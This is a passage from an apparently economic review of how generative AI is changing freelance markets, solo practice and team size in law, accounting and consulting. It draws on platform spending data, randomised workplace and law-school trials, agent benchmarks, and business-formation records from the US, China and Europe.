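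The commoditization result is therefore plausible and growing but not yet firm, and it mostly concerns translators and writers. The published exposure scores allow a rough estimate of contract losses in other kinds of work, assuming, as in the regression, that those losses are proportional to exposure.

| Kind of work on Upwork | Exposure score | Implied fall in contracts, whole period | Implied fall, last four quarters |
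|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, including legal translation | 0.80 | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Content writing | 0.62 | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Financial planning | 0.40 | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Accounting | 0.20 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Management consulting | 0.19 | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Law (all fields) | 0.15 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Bookkeeping | 0.14 | 1.3% | 1.7% |

The low scores for law and accounting are not very reassuring, because they come from a study published in 2024 that measured what a language model alone could speed up. AI agents now do far more of the work from start to finish.

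Clients who know how fast the work has become can also push prices down. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, most of whom used generative AI and also expected it to shrink their market. It concludes that when clients have the same tools, the faster time becomes the basis for the price. A freelancer who halves her hours then keeps little of the saving.

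### Where the companies' money went

Platform data show that clients posted fewer jobs, but not what they did instead. To study this, Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used records of what thousands of firms spent from 2021 to 2025. The records came from his employer, Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for businesses. He added up the firms' payments to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and to two AI suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

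The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the AI suppliers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later. The AI suppliers' gain in share was more than five times the marketplaces' loss, so most of the AI money must have come from somewhere other than freelancers' pay, or gone to things that firms had never bought before.

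To estimate how much AI spending replaces a dollar of freelance work, Stevens sorted firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. He expected the heaviest users of freelancers to have the most reason to try AI. By late 2025, the share of spending going to AI suppliers had risen by 0.8 percentage points more in the heaviest group than in the lightest, and the share going to marketplaces had fallen by about 15 points more. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the AI dollars spent per freelance dollar lost. Stevens estimates this at $0.03 for the heaviest group and $0.30 for the next group down. He thinks the true figure lies between the two.

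The estimate of three cents on the dollar isn't reliable enough to support a claim of such an enormous saving. The published numbers don't quite agree, since 0.8 divided by 15 is about five cents on the dollar, and the "20 to 25x" saving that Stevens mentions implies four or five. The way the groups were formed is a much bigger problem.

The heaviest group consists of firms that spent an unusually large share on freelancers in one particular quarter. Some of them did so because of a single large project, and their spending would have dropped afterwards with or without AI. Stevens reports a sign of this problem. The heaviest users were already spending significantly more on marketplaces in late 2021 than in the quarters he used as his baseline. He points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted.

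Suppose a firm cuts its freelance spending by $100, of which $80 was for a website project that ended and $20 was for writing that it now does with a $6 AI subscription. The firm spends 30 cents on AI for each dollar of freelance work that AI replaced, but dividing its AI spending by the full $100 cut gives six cents.

The method also misses some costs of using AI. Stevens says that he can't see spending on servers or on the engineers a firm hires to run its AI, and he left out Google, Meta and Microsoft because their AI products are hard to separate from the rest of their invoices. The data also leave out the hours that employees spend prompting and correcting a chatbot. A marketing manager who spends two hours on a blog post that used to cost $150 has saved her firm less than the drop in its card spending. Firms that use Ramp may not be typical, and Ramp has a commercial interest in data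 that show businesses how to cut spending.

Only the direction of the result holds up. Firms that had relied on freelancers cut back on them and increased their AI spending by more than other firms did.

### Clients who do the work themselves

If those firms now write their own copy with AI, the work has left the market, as a lawyer's work does when a client's in-house legal department takes it over. It has not moved to a large firm or another solo operator.

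Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork. Writing dominated the ChatGPT conversations they sampled, and content writing alone made up about 14.5% of them, compared with only 1.3% of Upwork posts. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. The share of posts for video and animation, which people did much less in ChatGPT, rose by about a third.

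The pattern held in 43 of the 63 categories checked, which either had relatively heavy ChatGPT use and lost share on Upwork or had relatively light use and gained share. Chance alone would have given about 32, so the pattern is real but inconsistent. Most of the 20 exceptions were categories that lost share although people rarely used ChatGPT for them, and something else must explain those losses.

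Professional services had mixed changes in their share of Upwork posts between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The share for corporate and contract law rose by 0.49 percentage points, and the share for international and immigration law rose by 0.41 points. Accounting and bookkeeping fell by 0.16 points to 3.8%, and financial planning fell by 0.10 points. Financial planning made up 3.7% of ChatGPT conversations and 0.4% of Upwork posts, which is consistent with people asking a chatbot what they might once have asked an adviser. A category's share can rise even as its number of posts falls, if the whole market is shrinking.

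The people in the ChatGPT sample aren't known to be Upwork clients, and many of their conversations were personal, so even this comparison doesn't directly show clients replacing freelancers. The report's emphasis on new kinds of project also suits both companies' interests, since OpenAI sells ChatGPT and Upwork would like investors and freelancers to believe that AI creates demand for its services.

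Posts that involved AI had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month. Their hourly contracts ran 41% more hours, while the posted hourly rate was only about 1.5% higher. Clients who still hire a freelancer for AI work seem to be buying bigger projects at about the same hourly rate. This gives some support to Goldfarb's view that AI lets one person do work that used to need several.

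Upwork (2026) makes larger claims in its annual Future Workforce Index. It reports that skilled freelancers rose from 28% to 38% of American knowledge workers in a year, and that those doing AI work earned 34% more per hour on its marketplace than those who weren't. The freelancer share comes from a survey of 2,400 people in March and April 2026. A ten-point rise in one year is well outside the survey's two-point margin of error, but it is extraordinary for a labour market, and small differences in who answered or how they understood the question could account for much of it. The share may also include people with full-time jobs who freelance at weekends.

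The 34% premium comes from comparing different people doing different work. Chin and colleagues, also using Upwork data, found a 9% gap in posted hourly rates, which shrank to 1.5% when they compared jobs of the same kind in the same month. Posted rates aren't earnings, so the two measures can differ, but most of the premium probably reflects the kind of work and worker.

Upwork, which earns money when people freelance and so has an interest in reporting good news, published mixed results. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% over the year, but earnings per contract fell by 13%, as one would expect if this work were becoming a commodity. In professional fields where experts had added AI to their work, volume grew by 72% and earnings by 22%.

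Freelancing could also be growing while the platforms shrink. A solo operator who finds clients by referral pays no fee to Upwork and appears in only one of these studies, the survey.

### What short remote jobs reveal about licensed work

The legal and accounting work on these platforms is a narrow slice of each profession, with little that resembles a trial or the audit of a listed company. Upwork's accounting and consulting freelancers most commonly list Microsoft Excel, data entry and bookkeeping as skills, while its legal freelancers list legal research, legal writing and contract drafting. In a traditional firm, juniors and paralegals would do most of this work, so the platforms are a fair guide to the tasks under the most immediate pressure from AI.

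Platform clients can also react faster. A company can stop posting jobs the week it decides a chatbot is good enough, while replacing a law firm that knows its history takes much longer. Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to jobs that combine many tasks over years. Platform data probably show the direction of change early but reveal little about its eventual size.

Licensing changes the comparison. A client can't replace a professional with AI where the law requires one, as it does in audit. A licence is also evidence of competence that AI can't forge as it can a cover letter. But it doesn't distinguish good lawyers from mediocre ones, and a client who regards all licence holders as adequate may choose the cheapest.

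Large professional firms are almost absent from freelancing platforms. Whether a company replaces three freelance analysts with Deloitte or with a chatbot subscription, the platform data show the same three lost contracts.

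## Experiments comparing individuals with AI to teams

Experiments can show how many people a piece of work takes with AI, which a contract's disappearance from Upwork doesn't show. Researchers can give AI to only some participants, chosen at random, and have judges grade the results without knowing who had it. Random assignment also addresses a weakness of the market data, in which the firms and freelancers that adopted AI already differed from the rest.

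### The Procter & Gamble experiment

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether AI can stand in for a colleague. The experiment took place in one-day online workshops at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The company usually starts new products in very small groups that pair research and development (R&D) staff with commercial staff. Participants worked on real problems from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming, and had to propose a solution, which could be a product, a package or a way of selling.

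The researchers randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side, who worked together by video call. The AI was a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and employees assigned to use it got an hour of training beforehand. Judges with business and technical backgrounds scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or under which condition. On average, more than three judges scored each proposal.

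The table reports the quality gain in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of scores among people who worked alone without AI.

| Condition | Proposals | Quality gain over working alone without AI | Average length in words | Chance of a top-10% proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | – | 381 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 0.24 | 412 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 886 | 7.7% |
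| Pair, with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 925 | 15.0% |

One person with AI scored slightly higher than two people without it, but the difference is within the margin of error, so it is safer to say they did about equally well. The gain of 0.37 is about 9.6% on the judges' scale. When one person already had AI, adding a second person barely raised the average score.

The AI proposals were more than twice as long, so the judges might have rewarded length. This is less likely because Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no link between length and score among the proposals written without AI.

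AI seems to have replaced some of the breadth that a colleague brings. Without AI, R&D staff working alone proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI. The equivalent in a law firm would be a property lawyer asking AI a question that she would once have asked a tax partner. AI also made up for some lack of experience. Among employees who seldom develop products, pairs without AI did no better than individuals without AI. Individuals in this group who used AI gained 0.32, about as much as pairs without AI that included a regular product developer (0.31). Regular developers working alone gained 0.43 from AI.

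The people who worked alone were Procter & Gamble employees, not solo operators. They had been at the company for about 12 years on average, and they used its data and its standard way of framing a problem. The experiment compares team sizes inside one firm, so its results fit a large firm halving its teams as well as they fit professionals leaving to work for themselves. The pairs were also mostly strangers who met for a day, and established teams may work better. On the other hand, the workshop removed the difficulty of finding a time when both people were free, which the company's executives had complained about. Procter & Gamble has given money to Harvard Business School's AI institute, and one of the researchers had been its paid consultant.

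### Who produced the very best proposals

Averages matter less in product development, where one excellent idea can make up for many poor ones. Pairs with AI had a 15% chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth of all entries, against 5.8% for individuals without AI. Neither individuals with AI nor pairs without it showed a statistically clear improvement over individuals without AI. If pairs with AI were no better than individuals with AI at producing top proposals, a gap as large as the observed one would still appear about 6% of the time, so the evidence that a human teammate helps is fairly good but not conclusive.

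However, a pair uses two people's time. If two people with AI worked separately, the chance that at least one would reach the top tenth would be 1 − (1 − 0.077)², or 14.8%, practically the same as for the pair. The pair therefore has an advantage per proposal but not per person. A company that can commission two proposals and keep the better one gains practically nothing from pairing people. A client with one lawsuit can't file two defences, so the quality of a single attempt matters more.

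Participants wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI, whether alone or in pairs. People with AI still ended up with better proposals because all five of their ideas were better to begin with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's tendency to agree with people weakened participants' judgment, or that people understood ideas less well when they hadn't worked them out for themselves.

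### Randomised trials in law

Experiments on legal work compare individuals with and without AI, not individuals with teams, but they cover tasks that junior lawyers do in a traditional firm. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an early experiment in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

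Newer tools improved quality too. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal product that bases its answers on sources it looks up. In the experiment, 127 students at two American law schools did six tasks, including a client email, a legal memo, a contract and the analysis of a complaint. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two with neither, in random combinations. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. At constant quality, that would cut a three-hour task to between about 80 minutes and two hours.

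*New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that students with AI did better work in four of the tasks. Quality did not improve in contract drafting, the only transactional task. Of the two AI tools, o1-preview improved the legal analysis in three tasks but invented more facts or sources than Vincent AI, which invented about as many as students working unaided.

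A third trial is more useful for judging whether AI helps strong or weak lawyers. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes how four of the school's professors had about 100 students summarise a set of legal materials, apply them to a client's problem and revise a memo. Students who used AI for the first task wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, and finished them sooner. They also did better when applying the materials to the client's problem, which everyone did without AI, perhaps because the AI had helped them understand the law.

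In the last stage, everyone revised with AI. Weak drafts often improved, while strong drafts sometimes got worse. No group revised without AI, so it is unclear whether AI made good lawyers' work worse. Grades are partly luck, so memos that scored unusually high the first time would tend to score lower the second time anyway, and unusually low ones higher.

### Consultants and accountants

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research site. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of 13 models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and evaluating a supplier's contract. Each task paid $15, or $30 if experienced peers graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

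With AI, people earned 81% more per minute before bonuses, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. The gains were much smaller, and statistically uncertain, for tasks that needed several tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But the participants had only a text chatbot, so this result is weak evidence about current AI agents, which can use those tools themselves.

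Merali also had the models do the analytical tasks on their own. The best models scored above 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people working unaided. People who used AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. Participants could have handed in the strong model's draft and collected the bonus, so many of them evidently didn't realise it was better than their own version. A client with access to a strong model could likewise skip the consultant, at least for work that a grader can judge from the written output alone.

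Evidence on accountants is weaker. *Human + AI in Accounting* had a registered plan to give AI to accountants at random, but the figures that drew attention compare accountants who used AI with those who didn't. CFO Brew (2025) reports that users supported 55% more clients a week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, but did not have significantly more distinct clients. They may have been serving the same clients more often, which would improve service without enlarging their practices. Early adopters may also have been more efficient already.

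### Why gains for weaker workers cut both ways

In several of these studies, the least skilled gained the most. Choi and colleagues found the largest quality improvements among the weakest students, although everyone saved about the same amount of time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews similar results. Among 5,172 customer support agents, AI raised productivity by 15% on average, mostly for the less experienced, while the quality of the best agents' work sometimes fell slightly. In another trial, AI slowed down experienced programmers working on code they knew well.

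Suppose a lease has ten problems, and each one a lawyer misses costs the client $1,000 on average. If an expert in leases finds nine and an ordinary lawyer finds six, the expert is worth up to $3,000 more to the client. If AI raises the expert's average to 9.5 and the ordinary lawyer's to nine, the expert is worth only up to $500 more.

If the expert works at a large firm and the ordinary lawyer in a two-person office, AI that narrows the gap in quality between them helps the small office, which can now offer nearly the same quality for less. If the expert works alone, the narrower gap removes most of the premium that made independence profitable. Prices and skill premiums are already under pressure among translators and writers on Upwork. The same improvement in AI could therefore produce more solo practices and lower incomes for the best of them. Large firms would also have to justify their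 fees by something other than the quality of the document, such as their insurance or their ability to put forty people on a case.

This pattern may not last if AI becomes autonomous. All of these trials gave people a tool that advised them or drafted for them, but in Ide and Talamàs's model, autonomous AI favours the most knowledgeable people instead.

### What short experiments leave out

Most of the tasks took no more than a few hours. Participants did not have to win clients, find out what they really wanted or explain bad news to them, and they could not be sued. A solo lawyer who saves two hours on a memo still has to insure herself and find someone to cover a hearing when she is ill, while a large firm spreads those costs over many people. The trials therefore provide much more evidence about producing documents than about running a practice.

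The legal participants were also students, who had more to gain from AI than an experienced partner would. The Procter & Gamble teams were pairs, so their results can't be extended to a merger team of twenty.

The age of the models biases the results in the other direction. The registration of the o1-preview and Vincent AI trial, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, dates it to October and early November 2024, and the Procter & Gamble workshops took place earlier. Both tested chatbots that answered one request at a time. Current agents open files, use software and return a finished product, and no randomised trial has yet compared a professional who supervises several of them with a team.

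### AI agents on whole assignments

Benchmarks, or standard sets of graded tasks, are more up to date, though they usually test the AI without a professional. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Epoch AI explains that judges compare the model's document or spreadsheet with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of the comparisons. However, the tasks are well specified, so someone has already decided what the client needs.

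Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include assignments in corporate law, management consulting and investment banking that take a professional several hours and require working across documents, spreadsheets and email. The best model had reached 75.5% by autumn 2026. But *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) is a harder set that includes law and finance, and the best model scored only 12% when the benchmark was released in November. That score also covers fields such as chip design, so it doesn't measure legal work specifically.

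What such scores mean for a solo operator depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose an assignment takes her six hours by hand, and checking an agent's version takes one. If the agent gets three out of four right and she redoes the rest, each assignment takes an average of 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.5 hours, and she can handle 2.4 times as many. If it gets one in eight right, the average is 6.25 hours and she would do better without it. In general, with a success rate p, a checking time c and a time d to do the work by hand, the agent saves time if

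p > c / d

The calculation assumes that she catches every failure. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 tax assignments that run from the client's first request to the finished work, includes one she might miss. A client, Anna, had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would keep a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that Anna would lose the break if the sale slipped past August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years.

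The agent's answer contained no errors, so a reviewer looking only for mistakes would have approved it. To add the warning, a reviewer had to already know the rule and think about delays. Skilled professionals keep more of their premium on assignments like this one than on a 26-minute task.

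## Records of who starts new businesses

Experiments can show that one person with AI matches two people without it for a day, but not whether that person then leaves their employer to work alone. Product launches, company registers and tax records show how many people start businesses, but much less about why.

### Solo and team launches on Product Hunt

Product Hunt is a website where people announce new software products and visitors vote on them. Each announcement lists the product's makers, and *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) uses these lists to separate solo launches from team launches. Its main data cover 160,143 launches from April 2020 to July 2025. Launches rose 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. Solo founders already made about 79% of launches before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI did not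 create the solo majority.

Kim and colleagues used difference-in-differences, with solo launches as the affected group and team launches as the comparison. The gap between the logarithms of the two groups' monthly counts was wider than in 2022 by 0.093 in 2023, 0.205 in 2024 and 0.621 in 2025. The last figure means that the ratio of solo to team launches was about 1.86 times its 2022 level (e^0.621 ≈ 1.86). If there were four solo launches for every team launch in 2022, there would be more than seven in 2025. Most of the change came in 2025, so newer tools, such as those that build a whole application from a description, may have mattered more than ChatGPT's release.

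The method's weak point is its comparison group, because teams got ChatGPT on the same day as solo founders. If AI had raised solo and team launches by 50% each, the method would have shown no effect. It can also exaggerate the shift to solo businesses. Suppose there are 400 solo launches and 100 by pairs, and AI leads 20 of the pairs to split up, with each partner launching alone. Solo launches rise to 440 and team launches fall to 80, so the ratio of solo to team launches rises by 37.5%, although the number of founders hasn't changed.

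Kim and colleagues reshuffled the solo and team labels 1,000 times and found that chance is unlikely to explain why solo launches grew faster than team launches. That test doesn't rule out causes other than AI. The gap between the groups had already widened by about 10% between 2021 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT. They attribute that widening to three unusual months in 2021. The results don't show how much of the difference AI caused.

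The share of solo launches whose makers posted no update on Product Hunt within twelve months rose from 95.1% to 97%, more than twice the rise for teams. This is weak evidence that AI made founders less committed, because the share was already so high and because it includes founders who improved their products without announcing it there.

Teams' share of the site's daily top ten launches, ranked by votes and other activity, rose from 49.7% to 53.0%, and nearly all of the gain went to teams of four or more. Teams' share of all launches fell, by two percentage points according to the paper's text and by 15 according to its regression table, which covers only about half of the launches. Votes are a rough measure of quality, since five makers can ask more friends to vote than one can. Solo founders still made about 45% of the top-ten launches.

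### Company registrations in China

Unlike records of software launches, company registers cover every industry, including law and accounting. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) used records of 12.8 million firms that registered in China from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into 166,156 hexagons of about five square kilometres each and compared hexagons within the same city. About 6% of hexagons counted as highly exposed to AI, meaning that someone there had filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019.

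The patents measure past invention, not whether a founder used a chatbot. Using them as a proxy for chatbot use relies on the idea that people near AI expertise take up new AI tools sooner. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, although people reached it indirectly and Chinese companies soon released their own versions.

After ChatGPT's release, the number of new small firms per quarter rose by about 7.7 more in a hexagonal map area exposed to AI than in an unexposed one in the same city, while the number of new large firms fell by about 3.1 more. Cai and colleagues define a small firm as one with registered capital below 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000), whatever its headcount. They calculate that the net increase made up 6% of all new firms in China. New firms had about two executives on average, and that number fell by less than 1%.

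The estimates are in numbers of firms, not percentages, and the exposed hexagons are mostly busy city districts. If small registrations rose by 70% everywhere for reasons unrelated to AI, a busy district with ten a quarter would gain seven, a quiet one with one a quarter would gain 0.7, and the difference would appear as an effect of AI. Small registrations did rise sharply across China after late 2022, while large ones fell. China also lifted most of its Covid restrictions within days of ChatGPT's release, and the industries with significant gains include retail, catering and entertainment, which those restrictions had hit hard.

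Cai and colleagues partly address this. Districts with unusually many patents outside AI showed almost no effect. The gain in small firms was only about 16% as large in districts whose earlier rate of new firms was high for their number of AI patents. Comparing each exposed hexagon with its five nearest unexposed neighbours gave results close to the original ones. These tests make the AI explanation more plausible, but they can't fully separate it from a recovery that was strongest in the same districts.

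Business services, which in Chinese statistics include law, accounting and consulting, had the second-largest gain, about one extra firm per exposed hexagon per quarter. Cai and colleagues left out individual household businesses, the legal form that most Chinese sole traders use, so their records undercount solo operators.

### American applications and businesses without employees

According to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*, Americans filed 501,609 business applications in October 2026. The Bureau expects 27,867 of these, under 6%, to lead to a business with a payroll within a year. Applications reached 5.6 million in 2025. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* cites a calculation by the trading firm Citadel Securities that applications have risen 24% since ChatGPT came out.

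*As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (Wink, 2026) reports that business applications from people who don't plan to hire have more than doubled since 2019, while applications from people who do have fallen below their 2019 level. But an application is little more than a request for a business tax number. Wink gives the example of a home health aide who files to take private clients at weekends while keeping her job. Full-time business owners have stayed at about 6.1% of working Americans, which suggests that many of the new applications are for side businesses.

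Founders may also be putting off hiring in businesses that used to need staff. The Census Bureau uses a model to predict which business applicants will hire, based on their industry and other details. In January 2026, the number of applications classed as likely employers was 15.1% higher than a year earlier, while applications that stated plans to hire were down 4.4%, according to a Bank of America Institute report covered by Fortune (2026). The two figures may have diverged because the model is based on data from founders who had no AI.

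Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, told the US Senate that AI may be part of the cause. She finds that since early 2024, solo self-employment and applications from businesses unlikely to hire have risen disproportionately in sectors more exposed to AI. This comparison is more informative than the national total, but sectors exposed to AI differ in other ways. Many involve office work that people can do from home, and remote work spread over the same few years.

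Tax records count businesses that have earned something. In 2022, professional, scientific and technical services had 4.01 million businesses without employees, according to the Census Bureau (2025). The category includes engineers, designers and programmers as well as lawyers and accountants. These businesses had receipts of $229.4bn, an average of about $57,000 each before expenses. In 2023 the number was 4.08 million, according to Carry, a company that sells services to self-employed people, which cites the Bureau's data. The increase of about 1.6% was smaller than the 2.1% for all industries, so there was no visible surge in the first year after ChatGPT's release.

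The number of solo businesses was growing long before generative AI. It rose every year from 1997 to 2023 except 2008, according to the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025). It grew by 4.9% in 2021 and 4.7% in 2022, the fastest rates in nearly two decades, and then more slowly in 2023. Much of the longer trend came from outside professional work. According to the Gig Economy Data Hub, the number rose by about 6 million between 2015 and 2023, and about 2.5 million of that increase was in transport and warehousing, which includes taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

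Before 2022, the Census Bureau assumed that a business with revenue above certain cutoffs must have staff, even if it reported none. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026) explains that the count of high-earning solo businesses rose sharply after the Bureau raised those cutoffs in 2022. The Bureau's *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology* advises against treating the figures as a continuous series, since a comparison of high-earning solo businesses in 2021 and 2023 partly reflects the new rule.

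### Europe

Tedeschi and colleagues, who work at the payments company Stripe, report that new business registrations have risen since 2017 by about 80% in France and 70% in Finland, and that growth clearly sped up in 2025. The growth began before generative AI, and other causes contributed, such as France doubling the revenue limits for its simplified self-employment scheme in 2018. The figures also cover all industries and don't subtract closures, so they don't show how many professionals now work alone.

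The number of sole practitioners in UK accountancy has fallen, which does not look like a surge of solo practice, even if some of them carried on alone as limited companies. No other British profession has an equally recent count for comparison.

### The one-person billion-dollar company

The idea of an enormous one-person business is older than ChatGPT. In 2021, the two writers in Stripe's *Byrne Hobart in conversation with Packy McCormick* discussed one-person companies selling shares to the public. Sam Altman made the idea a well-known forecast in early 2024, when he said that he and other technology executives were betting on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. His company, OpenAI, sells the tools such a founder would use.

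The companies usually cited as examples do not fit the forecast. Maor Shlomo had built a data company of more than 100 people before he set up Base44, which lets people create software by describing it to a chatbot. He built Base44 alone in four months, according to *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026). He had eight employees when the website company Wix bought it for about $80m in June 2025. Cai and colleagues mention Midjourney, Cursor and Perplexity, which grew quickly with few staff, but each has a team.

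Payroll figures can also leave out contractors. Gusto's *Not So Solo* reports that more than half of solo businesses use contractors in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. Gusto sells payroll services, so its customers probably pay contractors more often than other solo owners do. A founder with no employees and thirty regular freelancers has replaced a firm's managers with contracts, as Coase's theory allows, but she is not doing the work of thirty people herself.

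"Billion-dollar" normally refers to what investors would pay for a company, and its yearly revenue could be a tenth of that or less. Even so, solo businesses' revenue is far below that level. In 2022 the Census Bureau counted only five professional-services businesses without employees that took in more than $5m.

If such a company appeared in a professional market, it would barely change the number of firms or workers but could greatly change concentration. Suppose that in the invented market of $1,000m, which began with 212 firms and a Herfindahl index of about 962, one newcomer with no employees takes $300m from the other firms in proportion to their size. The number of firms rises to 213, the four-firm share rises from 48% to about 61%, and the index rises to 30² + 0.7² × 962, or about 1,371.

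The official American figures might miss this company. It has no payroll, so it would not be in the payroll tables, and its revenue is above the cutoff for the count of businesses without employees. It would appear only if the founder paid herself a salary, which would make it an employer with one employee.

### Survival and income

Starting a business is easier than earning a living from it. A study cited by the Minneapolis Fed found that only 3% to 14% of businesses without employees hired anyone over seven years. A solo operator who never hires may still be doing well, so income is a better test of whether a business supports its owner. Businesses without employees make up nearly four fifths of American businesses, but in 2023 they took in about $1.8 trillion, under 4% of the $50 trillion that the Census Bureau (2025) reports for all businesses.

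Stripe's data suggest that a few new founders are doing very well. Tedeschi and colleagues found that businesses that joined Stripe in 2025 were about 30% more likely to reach $1m in revenue within a year than those that joined in 2023. That figure includes businesses with staff. Carey, writing for Stripe, found that among startups with a single founder, median revenue fell by 23% in 2025 while revenue for the top tenth rose by 19%.

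The median can fall even if established solo founders earn as much as ever, because AI may let many beginners start businesses that earn almost nothing. Finding out whether established founders earn less requires following the same founders from year to year. Stripe's data also cover only businesses that use its payment system, and the company profits when more people start them.

### Opportunity or lost jobs

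An accountant might leave a $90,000 job because AI lets her serve clients alone, and earn $120,000. Another might lose the same kind of job because AI does the work, and earn $50,000 from a few bookkeeping clients while he looks for another job. Each would add one business without employees to the official count. Even without AI, people have started businesses when jobs were scarce. More law graduates set up alone after the recession of the early 1990s than in the boom at the end of the decade, and the Minneapolis Fed notes that business applications rose along with unemployment early in the pandemic.

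Tax and employment records that follow the same person over time could distinguish the two accountants. They would need to show whether her employer was cutting staff when she left, what she earned before leaving and two years afterwards, and whether she went back to a job when one came up. If AI mainly creates opportunity, most new solo professionals should have resigned from stable firms, and most should match their old income within a few years. If it mainly destroys jobs, solo practice should grow most among people whose employers were laying off staff, and many should return to employment when hiring recovers. Palagashvili told the Senate that timely federal measures of independent work remain limited.

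Tracking individuals would still miss the jobs that founders never offer. Wink describes a software founder who once planned to hire a dozen engineers but now, with AI doing more of the work, has three employees and hesitates to fill a junior post. Nobody has been laid off, so no worker's record shows a loss. To detect these missing jobs, researchers would have to compare how many people new firms hire in their first few years with how many similar firms hired before AI.

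## Law, accounting and consulting firms since 2025

Established firms are easier to track than new founders because they announce their mergers, often publish their revenue and, in law and audit, have to register. Accounting firms set a record for mergers and acquisitions in 2025, the largest law firm merger so far took effect in July 2026, and some of the biggest consultancies have shrunk. AI improved quickly over this period, but corporate takeovers were also booming, investors were buying into professional firms and many owners were nearing retirement, so AI is only one possible explanation for these changes.

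### The largest law firms

Hogan Lovells merged with the New York firm Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft, creating a firm with more than 3,200 lawyers and revenue above $3.6bn (Cox, 2026, *Hogan Lovells Cadwalader completes largest ever law firm merger*). A&O Shearman, formed by an earlier transatlantic merger, announced revenue of $3.5bn at its launch. HSF Kramer, formed by another transatlantic merger in 2025, had revenue of $2.4bn in its first results after the merger (Lewallen, 2026, *HSF Kramer hits $2.4bn in revenue in first post-merger results*).

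These mergers hardly affect the concentration of law as a whole. Merging two firms with percentage market shares a and b adds 2ab to the Herfindahl index, which has a maximum of 10,000. Mergers & Acquisitions' *The Next Roll-Up Target* (2026) puts the American legal market that interests investors at $400bn. Even if Hogan Lovells Cadwalader earned all its revenue in that market, its share would be 0.9%, and the merger could have added at most 0.4 points to the index. Concentration is more likely in narrow fields, such as takeovers worth billions, where clients consider only a few firms.

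The UK's 100 largest law firms are still growing, but the gap between the top ten and the rest is widening, according to the accounting firm PwC (Rose, 2026, *PwC*). PwC sells legal services and advises law firms, so it has a commercial interest in making them worry about their position.

*The scrambled competitive map*, by Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, reports that profit per lawyer at the 100 highest-earning US law firms has risen by nearly 54% since 2019. Consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter over the same period, so the real gain is closer to a fifth. Part of that gain came before ChatGPT. Clients still pay for about 90% of legal work by the hour, so saving hours with AI would not by itself have raised profits.

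Client demand explains the growth better. Companies announced $2.85 trillion of mergers and acquisitions in the first half of 2026, the strongest first half on record, and Kirkland & Ellis, Wachtell and Skadden led the rankings of legal advisers (Peacock 2026, *‘M&A is back with a bang’*).

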